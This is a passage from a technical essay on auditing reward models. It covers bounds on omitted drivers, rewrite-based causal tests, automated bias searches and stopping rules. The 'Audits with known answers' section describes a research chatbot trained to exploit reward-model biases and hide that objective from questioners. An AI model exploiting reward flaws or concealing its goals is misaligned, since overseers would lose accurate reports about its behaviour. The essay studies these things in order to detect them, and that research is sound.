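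It does show that overlap depends on more than the length of a representation. The MPNet embedding had far worse overlap than two others of the same length. Compressing MPNet and one of those others to 200 numbers improved overlap with little loss of fidelity, and moved both estimates inside the trial's confidence interval. The GPT-3.5 facts and SenteCon-Empath had the two highest robustness values. SenteCon-Empath, which scores a text on a modest number of word categories with the help of a language model, also came closest to the trial's result.

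To judge whether that estimate was robust in absolute terms, Lin and colleagues deliberately removed information and measured how much explanatory power was lost. Dropping the categories for movement, science, exercise or healing reduced it only a little. Hiding drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" reduced it much more, but a missing variable of that strength would still have left the estimate positive. The test covers only error from omitted variables, and sampling error alone could already have brought this estimate to zero. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to an audit of headings, because the drug is a fact about the writer rather than a property of the text.

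### "No stronger than length"

Removing known information and measuring the loss is a form of benchmarking, which uses a measured variable as a reference point for the missing one. An auditor might argue that no missing driver is stronger than length, then calculate how much bias a driver that strong could cause.

Cinelli and Hazlett show that using a measured variable's own partial R² values in the bound, as a yardstick for the missing driver, can be misleading even if the two are unrelated. In the constructed example, the proxy P explains 18% of the variation in formatting and 39% of the remaining variation in reward. With P as the yardstick, the bound gives a largest error of 0.20 and a range of possible weights from −0.14 to +0.27, which excludes the correct weight of −0.3.

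The formal method makes two corrections. First, P already explains some of the variation in formatting, so an equally strong driver explains a larger share of what remains. Second, holding formatting fixed makes P and the missing driver correlated, which distorts how strong P appears. After these corrections, a driver as strong as P explains 22% of the remaining variation in formatting and 100% of the remaining variation in reward. The possible weights range from −0.30 to +0.43, which just includes the correct one. The method succeeds here because the part of U that P can't predict happens to be exactly as strong as P.

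In *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis*, Basu (2023) objects that the formal method assumes the missing variable is uncorrelated with the measured ones. Basu proves that without this assumption, the comparison gives a lower limit on the missing variable's strength instead of an upper one.

The comparison can be far off, as in the earlier example where politeness is named and playfulness is not. Polite answers contain more formatting and playful ones less, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose each trait alone predicts 10% of the variation in formatting. An auditor who correctly says that playfulness is no stronger than politeness would calculate that playfulness explains at most 11% of the variation that politeness leaves unexplained, but it explains 33%. Because the two traits tend to occur together and have opposite effects on formatting, each partly hides the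 other's effect and looks weak on its own.

Cinelli and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the comparison only to the part of the missing variable that the measured ones can't linearly predict. For that part, the upper limit is correct. But the auditor then has to judge how strong playfulness would be after removing whatever politeness predicts, which is hard even for a named trait. Assuming a limit on the correlation between the traits would also restore an upper bound. If two traits are equally strong on their own, the auditor must multiply the formal figure for the concept by up to (1 + c) / (1 − c), where c is the largest correlation the auditor allows. This factor is 3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 19 for 0.9. Diegert and colleagues designed their ratio of missing to measured influence to allow for such correlations.

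*Benchmarking the Unobserved* (Popdonchev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests the formal method in simulations where the missing variable is known. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 observations, five measured variables and one missing variable of adjustable strength. The benchmark was whichever measured variable gave the widest bound. When the measured variables were all equally strong, the bound contained the true bias almost every time until the missing variable reached about 80% of their strength. The bound contained the bias half the time when the missing variable was 94% as strong as the measured ones, and 29% of the time when it was just as strong.

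As the missing variable grew stronger, the robustness value and every other reported measure looked better, so the usual statistics did not show that the bound's assumption was false. This finding is more useful than the failure of the bound itself, which is expected when its assumption is false.

The same thing happens in the constructed example. Doubling the effect of U from 1 to 2 doubles the bias from 0.6 to 1.2. The added bias raises the short weight from 0.3 to 0.9, which makes the weight look harder to overturn. The robustness value rises from 31% to 43%, and the second breakdown point from 12.3% to 24%.

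Popdonchev also found that the bound recovered when the missing variable had a correlation of about 0.3 with one of the measured ones. This is compatible with Basu because the simulated variables all pushed in the same direction, so controlling for one removed part of the bias from the other. Playfulness and politeness affect formatting in opposite directions, so controlling for only one of them could increase the bias. Popdonchev's measured variables were also independent of each other, unlike most features of writing.

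In another simulation, one measured variable was much stronger than the rest. The bound then allowed for a missing variable about 50% stronger than before, although the threat to the estimate had not changed. In an audit, length would often be the dominant variable. Using it as the benchmark gives a wide bound, which is cautious, but the auditor still has to justify the assumption that no missing variable is stronger than length.

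Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace. Attackers bombed villages indiscriminately but targeted women for sexual violence, so a researcher can defend gender as the yardstick by arguing that, within a village, no missing variable predicts who was harmed as well as gender does. An auditor has no comparable knowledge of what determined the formatting in a collection of responses, unless the auditor generated the responses. Popdonchev recommends defending the choice of yardstick explicitly and showing results for missing variables two, three and five times as strong as the one chosen.

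For a reward model, the auditor only has to make the comparison for the concept, because the share of the reward is already known to be 100%. The auditor then claims that nothing left out of the vocabulary predicts formatting better than length does. Training a model to predict formatting from the rest of the text can refute this claim but can't prove it.

### Which error the bound limits

Each concept needs its own bound on the error in its weight, because an unnamed driver that barely affects the weight on politeness may reverse the sign of the weight on formatting. Even narrow bounds for every concept would not show how many unnamed drivers there are or whether any are harmful.

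Suppose the reward model in the constructed example also gives 4 extra points to correct answers, which make up half of the collection and have no more formatting than incorrect ones. Rewarding correctness is desirable and doesn't bias the weight on formatting, but it raises S from 0.8 to 2.15. The bound becomes almost three times as wide, and a driver that explains 1.9% of formatting could now cancel the weight.

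A rare driver can be harmful yet barely affect the bound. If the model instead gives 4 extra points for a meaningless phrase that occurs in one in 1,000 responses, again regardless of formatting, S rises only from 0.80 to 0.81.

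## Testing an explanation by rewriting responses

A sensitivity bound always rests on an assumption about drivers that nobody has measured. An auditor of a reward model can sometimes avoid this assumption by editing a response and scoring it again, whereas an economist can't go back and change a worker's schooling. In the constructed example, r = −0.3M + 1.0U. If an edit adds one unit of formatting M and doesn't change the unnamed driver U, the reward falls by 0.3, which is the correct effect of formatting. The auditor doesn't need to know what U is or how often it occurs with formatting.

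Edits are also cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the rewrites. But it is hard to make an edit that changes only one attribute of the text.

### Edits that reverse a preference

Jiang and colleagues start from two responses that a reward model has already ranked. They ask GPT-4o which words in a response relate to each of their fifteen attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness. Then, for each attribute, they prompt it to make the preferred response worse or the other one better, mainly by changing those words. They call a new version a counterfactual if it reverses the ranking and a semifactual if it doesn't. An attribute's flip rate is the share of pairs in which editing it reverses the ranking.

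The test used three small reward models and 150 pairs of responses from each of three datasets. On the two datasets with short answers, the method found edits to both responses that reversed the model's preference in 69% and 80% of pairs, compared with at most 26% for two other ways of generating edits. On the third dataset, which has long answers, the method's rate was 33%. The flip rates also reflected a known difference between the models. Only one of the three had been trained on the harmlessness data, and on preferred responses from that data it was most sensitive to edits of harmlessness and a few related attributes.

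However, a flip rate for clarity can also reflect changes in other attributes, because the second prompt asks GPT-4o to make the edited response better or worse overall than its rival. An edit meant to make an answer less clear may therefore make it less accurate too. The edits also weren't small. Their average word-level edit distance was 0.65 on the harmlessness data, where 0 would mean no change. Such edits are suited to explaining individual decisions, which requires both examples that reverse the reward model's preference and examples that don't. But flip rates also depend on how far apart the two original scores were, since changing an attribute with only a weak effect can reverse a close comparison.

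In one follow-up test, Jiang and colleagues used a much cleaner edit. GPT-4o had often made responses like "What do you mean?" less appropriate by inserting "the hell". They collected 110 such pairs and counted how often each reward model preferred the rude version. The smallest models preferred it in 51%, 56% and 75% of pairs, and two stronger eight-billion-parameter models in 30% and 15%. The two versions differ in little else, so this is good evidence that the phrase itself can raise the score.

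### How the omitted driver returns

Suppose that a rewriting model asked to add formatting also tidies the argument a little, so that each added unit of M raises U by s. Then

measured effect = −0.3 + 1.0 × s

If s is 0.2, the auditor measures −0.1 instead of −0.3. At 0.3 the measured effect is zero, and above that it has the wrong sign. At 0.6 the auditor measures +0.3, the same wrong estimate as the regression on unedited responses. The same omitted variable formula applies, but the slope now comes from how the rewriter edits rather than from the audited responses.

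There is some reason to expect the two slopes to have the same sign. Language models learn to write from texts in which formatting and care may already occur together, so asking for one may well produce some of the other. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses edited answers to train reward models, acknowledges that changing one attribute can change others even when the instruction asks for a minimal change. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses GPT-4 rewrites meant to add rich formatting or references to answers, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

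An edit can also change too little. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that if an edit deletes a person's race from a question but leaves the name, a language model may infer the race from the name. This is less of a problem when the edit replaces a value with another instead of deleting it. A reward model could likewise infer from an answer's jargon that an expert wrote it, even after an edit removes the statement "I am a doctor".

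Asking another language model to check the edits helps only partly. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four judges on passages with an altered claim, such as one where "often" became "always". The judges wrongly approved the alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only change. A checklist reduced these errors by 24 to 76 points, but it can only contain properties that somebody has named, so it can't include U.

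Another precaution is to measure how much the score changes after edits that shouldn't matter. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that without such a baseline, a researcher may credit a targeted edit with a change that almost any edit would have caused.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, builds a baseline into every comparison. For a response without the concept, the obvious procedure is to add the concept and compare the new score with the original. RATE instead has the rewriter remove the concept again, and compares the two rewritten versions:

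single rewrite: score of the version with the concept added − score of the original

double rewrite: score of the version with the concept added − score of that version with the concept removed again

If a response already has the concept, the rewriter removes it and then restores it. The estimated effect is the average of the differences over all responses.

One of their examples tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't. The original review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote this version to start with "It" again, keeping the corrected spelling, and the score was still −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by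 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect.

In the full experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The more typos they added, the more an initial vowel seemed to lower the score, in both a plain comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate. The RATE estimate stayed near zero. They also tested the effect of length on a sentiment classifier's score. That effect should be near zero too. They resampled the reviews in steps until every positive one was long and every negative one short. The comparison of averages changed strongly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

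On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates than a comparison of averages for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger estimates for the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias toward long answers may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons.

One published example makes this less certain. A short, untidy answer about the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, a longer version 0.174, and the version shortened again 0.163. The estimated effect of length is about 0.04 from the single rewrite and about 0.01 from the double rewrite. GPT-4o also tidied the spelling and layout, which probably explains part of the gap between the estimates. But the shortened version still describes the first advantage in more words than the original did. If the second rewrite doesn't fully undo the added length, RATE underestimates the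 effect of length.

### Errors that the second rewrite leaves in place

The proof that RATE is correct on average needs two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same pattern whether it adds the concept or removes it, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the concept. The constructed example shows what happens when the first assumption holds and when it fails. Each row starts from an unformatted response, and the correct answer is −0.3:

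| What the rewriter does to U | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.5 in the first rewrite and keeps it there in the second | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Raises it by 0.2 when adding formatting, lowers it by 0.2 when removing formatting | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Raises it by a further 0.5 in every rewrite | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The second rewrite cancels a change that both versions share, such as corrected typos. It can't cancel a change that is added and removed along with the concept, because only one of the two versions contains it. When improvements accumulate, the double rewrite's error is as large as the single rewrite's, but in the opposite direction. Responses that start with formatting would then give +0.2 instead of −0.8, so the errors cancel only if the audit contains equal numbers of responses that start with and without formatting.

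Some of Reber and colleagues' rewrites also change other things tied to the target concept. One response listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares students for. When asked for negative sentiment, GPT-4o wrote what the degree is "unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When asked for positive sentiment again, it restored the claim, and the score rose to 0.109. RATE attributes the whole difference to sentiment, although the negative version also no longer answered the question.

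Reber and colleagues propose checking for uncancelled errors by changing the mix of responses. When they made helpful answers in the data increasingly likely to be complex, the RATE estimate for helpfulness stayed nearly constant. An estimate can stay constant and still be wrong if the error comes from the rewriter. In the second row of the table, for example, RATE gives −0.1 however strongly M and U are correlated in the audit. The experiment with initial vowels couldn't reveal this kind of error, since there is no obvious reason for a rewriter to write better or worse after a vowel.

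The assumption of additive effects matters when a concept has a different effect in organized and disorganized text. If headings help only disorganized answers and the rewriter organizes every answer it rewrites, RATE will estimate that headings have no effect, which is true of the rewritten answers but not of the originals.

Instead of rewriting twice, one can compare each edit with a control edit. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do this for verbosity and emoji, two of their seven attributes, when they look for each attribute's trace in a reward model's internal state. They subtract the change that a matched control rewrite causes. They also reserve one extra dimension for changes that different kinds of rewrite share. Both steps remove shared changes, so a side effect that occurs only with the concept would remain here too.

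### Keeping the named concepts and changing the rest

An auditor can also reverse the experiment by holding every named concept fixed and varying everything else. If the reward still changes, the vocabulary is insufficient, because the change must come from something outside it.

The auditor would ask a language model for many new versions of each response, score them on all the concepts and discard those whose concept scores had changed. The auditor would then compute the variance of the reward among the remaining versions of each response, average it over responses and divide by the total variance to estimate how much unnamed drivers contribute. Unlike the variance within groups of existing responses, this estimate doesn't depend on finding two responses that happen to match. If the versions all make the same factual claims, a reward for correctness can't inflate the result.

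Nobody seems to have published this exact test for a reward model. The closest work is *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which applied 28 changes that should preserve either the meaning of a text or the ranking of two responses. In one of them, Llama 3 paraphrased both the prompt and the responses. This lowered the accuracy of a reward model that the researchers had trained in the standard way by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary conversations, 6.6 on harder ones and 11.8 on safety questions.

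Accuracy measures only part of the effect, because a ranking stays the same when both scores change equally or when the change is smaller than the gap between them. Wu and colleagues also found large changes in the raw rewards, and they call their accuracy results a possible "lower bound" on the models' brittleness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persisted after a language model paraphrased every response, which may be because the scores changed without changing the rankings.

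These studies didn't hold a list of named concepts fixed, so some of the changes in reward may come from concepts such as length. Other work is less directly relevant. *Poolwise* (2026) rewords the prompt instead of the response. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) defines a quantity close to the one needed here, the variance of scores across versions of a response with the same meaning, but for a language model acting as a judge. It compares this with the variance across exact repeats, which is practically zero for a reward model.

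Keeping the meaning fixed seems feasible. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase responses with as little shared wording as possible, and reports that a manual check found 39 of 40 paraphrases valid. Holding twenty concept scores fixed as well would be harder, and the auditor might have to discard most versions.

The test will usually underestimate the effect of unnamed variation, because it measures only the variation that the rewriter produces. In the constructed example, unnamed variation accounts for 88% of the variance in reward. If the rewriter varies U with a standard deviation of only 0.4 around its original value, the test gives 0.16 / 0.73, or 22%. Paraphrases by one model will tend to share that model's style, so the test would barely detect a reward for a particular model's style. Using several rewriters would help with this,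 but rewording English answers would still not reveal a rare driver such as a preference for Spanish responses that contain a colour word.

The result isn't a strict lower limit, though. Coarse concept scores can miss small differences in a named concept, and the test counts the effect of those differences as unnamed. A rewriter could also use stranger wording than the audited responses do, which would make the reward vary more.

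Finding such variation can be useful even if nobody knows the cause. Wu and colleagues trained another reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The loss of accuracy from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary conversations and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety questions, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on the harder conversations. The new model was 3 to 6 points less accurate on the original texts in these categories.

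### What an edit can establish

Scoring a response before and after an edit shows with certainty whether those two texts receive different rewards. Averaging the differences over many responses shows how the rewriting procedure changes the reward on those responses. Measuring this average effect requires no assumption about unnamed drivers, and the effect is all a developer needs to know before using the same procedure on similar answers.

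To attribute a change in score to the concept, an auditor has to argue that the edit changed nothing else that affects the score. That argument is easiest to make when a program can do the editing, for example by deleting the symbols that mark headings. For a concept like helpfulness, the wording of the rewrite instruction partly determines what the auditor measures. Reber and colleagues note that asking for a "more helpful" response and asking for one with additional relevant information produce different rewrites, and so measure different attributes. Some responses can't sensibly be rewritten to have the concept. When GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative sentiment, it rewrote the question to ask whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

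An auditor can't instruct a rewriter to change a driver that nobody has named. *RewardExplainer* doesn't use a fixed list of attributes, but each of its candidate explanations is still a sentence that a rewriter has to follow. In special cases, the auditor can choose a rewriter that makes the change without being told what it is. For example, an auditor who suspects a preference for Qwen's style could have a Qwen model paraphrase the answers, but the paraphrases would also differ in everything else that Qwen does differently.

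*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) describes a way to edit a text without first naming the feature to change. The method learns which feature has the largest effect on an outcome, considering only features that many texts have and many lack. It then shifts a text's numerical representation toward that feature and converts the result back into words. In the main example, the texts are course descriptions and the outcome is enrolment. The search is restricted to style, with content held fixed, so that the edit doesn't turn a statistics course into a chemistry course.

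An auditor could score the resulting texts and check whether the reward rises as predicted. If it does, something the method changed affects the reward, but the auditor still has to compare the texts to find out what. The method also requires both kinds of text to be common, which makes it less likely to find rare drivers.

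## Searching for drivers that nobody has listed

An auditor needs a description of an unlisted driver before testing it by editing responses. Movva and colleagues got descriptions from a sparse autoencoder. In several 2026 projects, researchers instead show a language model many scored responses, ask it which features seem to raise the reward model's score, and test its guesses with edits.

### From guesses to tested biases

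Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. They chose 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or asking for the assistant's opinion of politicians, and ran the same search on each:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads several responses to a prompt, along with their rewards, and lists properties that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention biases, so that it won't just repeat well-known ones.
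2. **Merge.** A language model groups proposals that mean the same thing and keeps one from each group.
3. **Test.** A rewriter produces versions of each response with and without the property. The researchers record the average difference in reward, and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, prefers the version with the property.
4. **Refine.** The proposals that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge go forward, and a language model writes variations on them. Testing and refining then repeat.
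5. **Report.** The researchers retest the survivors on new prompts with rewriters from three companies, correct for the number of tests, and remove the remaining duplicates by hand.

Seventeen candidates from seven topics remained. On another set of unseen prompts, ten of them significantly raised the reward, and the judge significantly disfavored them.

The strangest candidate driver was putting three spaces between words, which raised the reward by 0.41. It started as "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40. One variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76, but the next, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91. The search found triple spacing only because one of the sampled responses contained a typo.

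A description of a reward model's preference can pass every test and still be too narrow. For questions about made-up events, one description the search produced was adding a short quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that the preference was broader, so they tested invented details of any kind. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the responses with them only 16% of the time.

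The search discards any property that the judge rates favorably. This makes sense for finding faults, but those properties can also bias the weight on a named concept. An auditor who wants to correct that weight should keep every property that changes the reward.

### Training a model to explain rewards

*RewardExplainer* trains a small language model that can explain any pair of responses without a new search. GPT-4o first wrote explanations for 4,825 pairs, in the form of short "mechanisms" such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity", and the small model learned to imitate them. It then proposed mechanisms for 4,000 pairs, and the researchers tested each mechanism twice:

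- **Add test:** a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and the reward should rise.
- **Remove test:** a rewriter removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, and the reward should fall.

Finally, the small model learned through DPO to favour mechanisms that had passed both tests over ones that hadn't.

The evaluation used 300 new pairs with three mechanisms each. These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX, with a four-billion-parameter explainer:

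| Source of the mechanisms | Pass add test | Pass remove test | Pass both | Preference prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations (Jiang and colleagues' fixed attributes) | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Explainer after imitation only | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
| Explainer after DPO | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

On two other reward models, the best explainers passed both tests for 41% and 45% of mechanisms.

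A change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass. Almost every edit changes a reward model's score a little, so if edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of mechanisms would pass both tests by luck. Measuring the pass rate of unrelated edits would show how much of the 48% is due to luck.

The trained explainer may also outperform the other methods because it learned mainly to describe differences that really exist between the two responses, rather than to tell which of those differences affect the reward. Before any editing, a language model checks that the behaviour is clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response and rejects the mechanism if it isn't. The trained explainer's percentages match whole-number counts out of all 900 mechanisms, which suggests that rejected mechanisms count as failures. The trained explainer has no advantage among mechanisms that pass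 the add test, where 74% of its mechanisms also pass the remove test, compared with 77% for the contrastive explanations and 78% for GPT-4o.

The edits can also change more than the mechanism they are meant to test. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the lower-scoring answer wrongly suggested that they have wings. To test the mechanism "directly answers the question before providing additional context", the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit had also added a clear, correct statement to a confused answer.

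The researchers used the explainer to look for biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 response pairs, they kept mechanisms that passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with people. After merging, six remained, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and precise statements of uncertainty. They trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such biases rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the biases accounts for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

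### Predicting a preference without causing it

The 92% in the table is how often a language model picked the winning response when asked which of the two better fit the explainer's mechanism. The model saw both responses but not their scores. The explainer already knew which response had won when it wrote the mechanism, so the 92% doesn't measure how well it forecasts winners. Any true statement about what sets the winner apart will pass this test. If only the winner happens to mention cats, "mentions cats" predicts the preference perfectly, even if cats have no effect on the reward.

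At least 43% of the mechanisms for FsfairX identified the winning response but failed at least one edit test. Such a failure doesn't prove that the behaviour has no effect, because the edit may have been poor or the behaviour may help one response but not the other.

Even a genuine forecast can be correct while misidentifying the cause. In the constructed example, formatting lowers the reward but tends to occur with an unnamed driver that raises it. If both follow normal distributions, the rule "the more formatted response wins" is correct for 61% of random pairs, but it would fail every add test in which the edit changed only formatting.

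*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method developed at OpenAI that trains a language model to write grading rubrics that lead a judge to agree with a reward model. For a reward model trained on choices by people similar to ChatGPT users, a judge using the rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs. According to one rubric, the reward model favors concrete deliverables "even if minor inaccuracies", and Sodhi and colleagues warn that training a chatbot on this reward could increase hallucinations. They didn't test the rubric by editing responses, so the reward model may be responding to something else that tends to accompany concrete deliverables.

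*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes more carefully between patterns that predict a label and patterns that a classifier uses. A language model proposes patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text. A pattern is kept if it is associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The researchers then edit the pattern out of texts and check whether a trained classifier changes its predictions.

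They tested ten such patterns on two classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by ten, yet neither classifier relied on it. Models trained on the same data can therefore have different drivers, and a strong pattern in the data may not be a driver.

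Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery stage to RewardBench 2 and found many patterns that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones in most of its six subsets. In the safety subset, for example, apologetic refusals had 161 times the odds of being the preferred response. They describe some of these patterns as known reward model biases, but they examined only the benchmark's labels and didn't test a reward model.

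None of the 95 candidate patterns survived in the subset on precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether this subset has no surface patterns or has patterns that their programs can't express. The second is plausible because whether an answer obeys "don't use the letter u" depends on the instruction as well as the answer. Their programs also can't capture topic or style, which are obvious places to look for unnamed drivers.

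### Scoring every one-token answer

An auditor can search for drivers without proposing any first by scoring every possible answer, if the answers are short enough. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The lists contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

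Two models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. One ranked "LOVE" highest and put words for violent crimes at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. The word "homosexuals" appeared among those fragments. Few auditors would have included "names a minority group" in a list of style concepts, but the word's low score was easy to notice in a complete ranking.

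Christian and colleagues checked this kind of result against a website where volunteers rank more than 7,000 things and ideas. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the volunteers and averaged about 6,600th among the reward models. The volunteers aren't representative of the public, but the gap is very large.

Explaining a complete set of scores still requires named concepts. Christian and colleagues noticed that common words tended to score higher. In a regression for the question about the "best" thing ever, this held in all ten models, but in only two after they controlled for how positive each word was. For the "worst" thing, the same control raised the number from seven to eight. Common words may also be better answers to such questions, in which case answer quality is an omitted variable.

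The method can't go much beyond one token, because even the smaller list gives about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to push the score up or down. It finds extreme examples, many of them ungrammatical, which are a poor guide to ordinary responses. One-word answers also have no headings, argument or consistent tone, so they can't reveal drivers that depend on these features.

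Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models inherit some of their values from the language models they are built on. Comparing reward models built on different language models could therefore expose drivers that did not come from the preference data and help an auditor decide where to look.

### Audits with known answers

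The results of a search don't show which drivers it missed. To measure how many it misses, researchers plant biases and check how many an auditor can find.

Wang and colleagues tested the first step of their search by adding a bonus to a reward model's scores for responses with one of three properties: an opening such as "Sure", headings, or lists. They also added random noise to stand in for all other drivers. A language model could still propose the right property when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It did best when many of the sampled responses had the property and many lacked it. A driver present in one response in 1,000 would usually be absent from the sample, so nobody could propose it from the data.

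Each of these success rates comes from only ten trials. The planted properties are also familiar, so a language model might suggest headings without evidence from the scores. Planting something odd, such as a bonus for colour words in Spanish responses, would be a harder test.

That Spanish bias comes from Marks and colleagues' list of 52 biases, which they planted in a chatbot rather than a reward model. The chatbot learned from artificial documents that reward models have these biases, then learned to exploit them and hide that it was doing so. Four teams tried to discover its objective. According to *Diff Mining*, some failed even after tens of hours.

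Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this chatbot from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. After being trained to hide its objective, the chatbot almost never revealed it in conversation, even when the questioner already knew it. Looking inside the model was more promising, because one SAE feature became active when the chatbot exploited several biases, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. But Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether an auditor who didn't already know the objective would have recognised what the feature meant.

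*Diff Mining* compares the chatbot's next-token predictions with those of the original Llama model on ordinary web text, and lists the tokens that training made more likely. The list included words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate", which supposedly raises the scores that the biased reward models give recipes. Colour words appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor would still have to work out why "chocolate" was on the list, and the method doesn't apply directly to a reward model, which returns a score instead of predicting tokens.

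A planted bias can also be too easy to find because of how the test data is built. *How to train your model organism* (2026) plants biases in models that answer medical questions. If an auditor saw only wrong answers from cases where the bias applied and only right answers from comparison cases, they could find the bias just by studying the mistakes. The researchers therefore matched the two sets of answers for accuracy. For the race bias, they also added random ethnicities to the comparison questions so that a mention of ethnicity wouldn't reveal the bias.

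### When to stop searching

Suppose an auditor examines 300 random pairs and finds no driver outside the vocabulary. If such drivers showed up in 1% of pairs, the chance of finding none would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that they appear in fewer than about 1% of pairs. The limit is about 3 divided by the number of pairs, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 pairs.

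This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but 300 pairs of answers to ten prompts would not be. It also assumes that the search never misses a driver that is present. If the search detects only 40% of the biases planted to test it, the limit rises from 1% to 2.5%.

Most searches find some mechanisms, and the auditor can then use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how likely the next pair is to show a new one. The estimate uses the number of mechanisms that have appeared only once. Suppose 12 of the mechanisms found in 200 pairs appeared in one pair each, all in different pairs. Any of the 200 pairs was equally likely to come last, and if any of those 12 pairs had come last, it would have shown a mechanism not seen in the other 199. The chance that the next pair shows a new mechanism is therefore about 12 / 200, or 6%.

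The same reasoning suggests that the search of Skywork-V2-8B was far from complete. Seven of the 20 topics produced candidates, and no candidate came from more than one topic. If the topics were a random sample, another topic would have about a 35% chance of producing a new candidate.

The estimate depends on how the auditor merges duplicates. If 8 of the 12 rare mechanisms are rewordings of common ones, the chance falls to 2%. Applying the formula to a list that somebody has already filtered would be a mistake. When *RewardExplainer* condenses the mechanisms from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences, for example, it removes those that are too specific to a task or subject, which may well be the ones that appeared only once.

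Both rules cover only drivers that the search can express. If drivers show up in a share p of pairs, and the search recognises them with probability d, the chance of finding none in n pairs is

(1 − pd)^n

If the search can't express a driver, d is zero and this chance is 100%, no matter how common the driver is or how many pairs the auditor examines. Such a driver can even make the Good-Turing estimate look better. For example, an explainer might describe a preference for Qwen's style as "uses concise, direct wording" in one pair and "organises the answer clearly" in the next. The auditor would count two familiar mechanisms and conclude that little remained to be found.

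## From audited responses to the responses of a trained model

Regression weights, bounds and search results all describe the responses that an auditor examined. A developer then uses the reward model to train a language model, so users read different responses from the ones audited. A statement that was true of the audited responses can be false of the new ones, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

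### Best-of-16 in the constructed example

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, r = −0.3M + 1.0U. Assume that formatting M and the unnamed driver U follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.6, as in the audit. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a property whose correlation with the reward is c rises by an average of 1.77c standard deviations. The correlation is 0.96 for U and 0.35 for M, so the chosen answers have on average about 1.70 standard deviations more of U and 0.62 more of M. Formatting increases even though its weight is negative, because answers with more U tend to have more formatting.

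The chosen answers score 1.51 points above average. The short regression, which gives formatting a weight of +0.3, attributes 0.19 of this to formatting and leaves 1.32 unexplained. In the audit, the unexplained part of the reward is within 1.57 points of zero for 95% of answers. That range is not a limit on what unnamed drivers can do, because about 30% of the best-of-16 answers exceed it.

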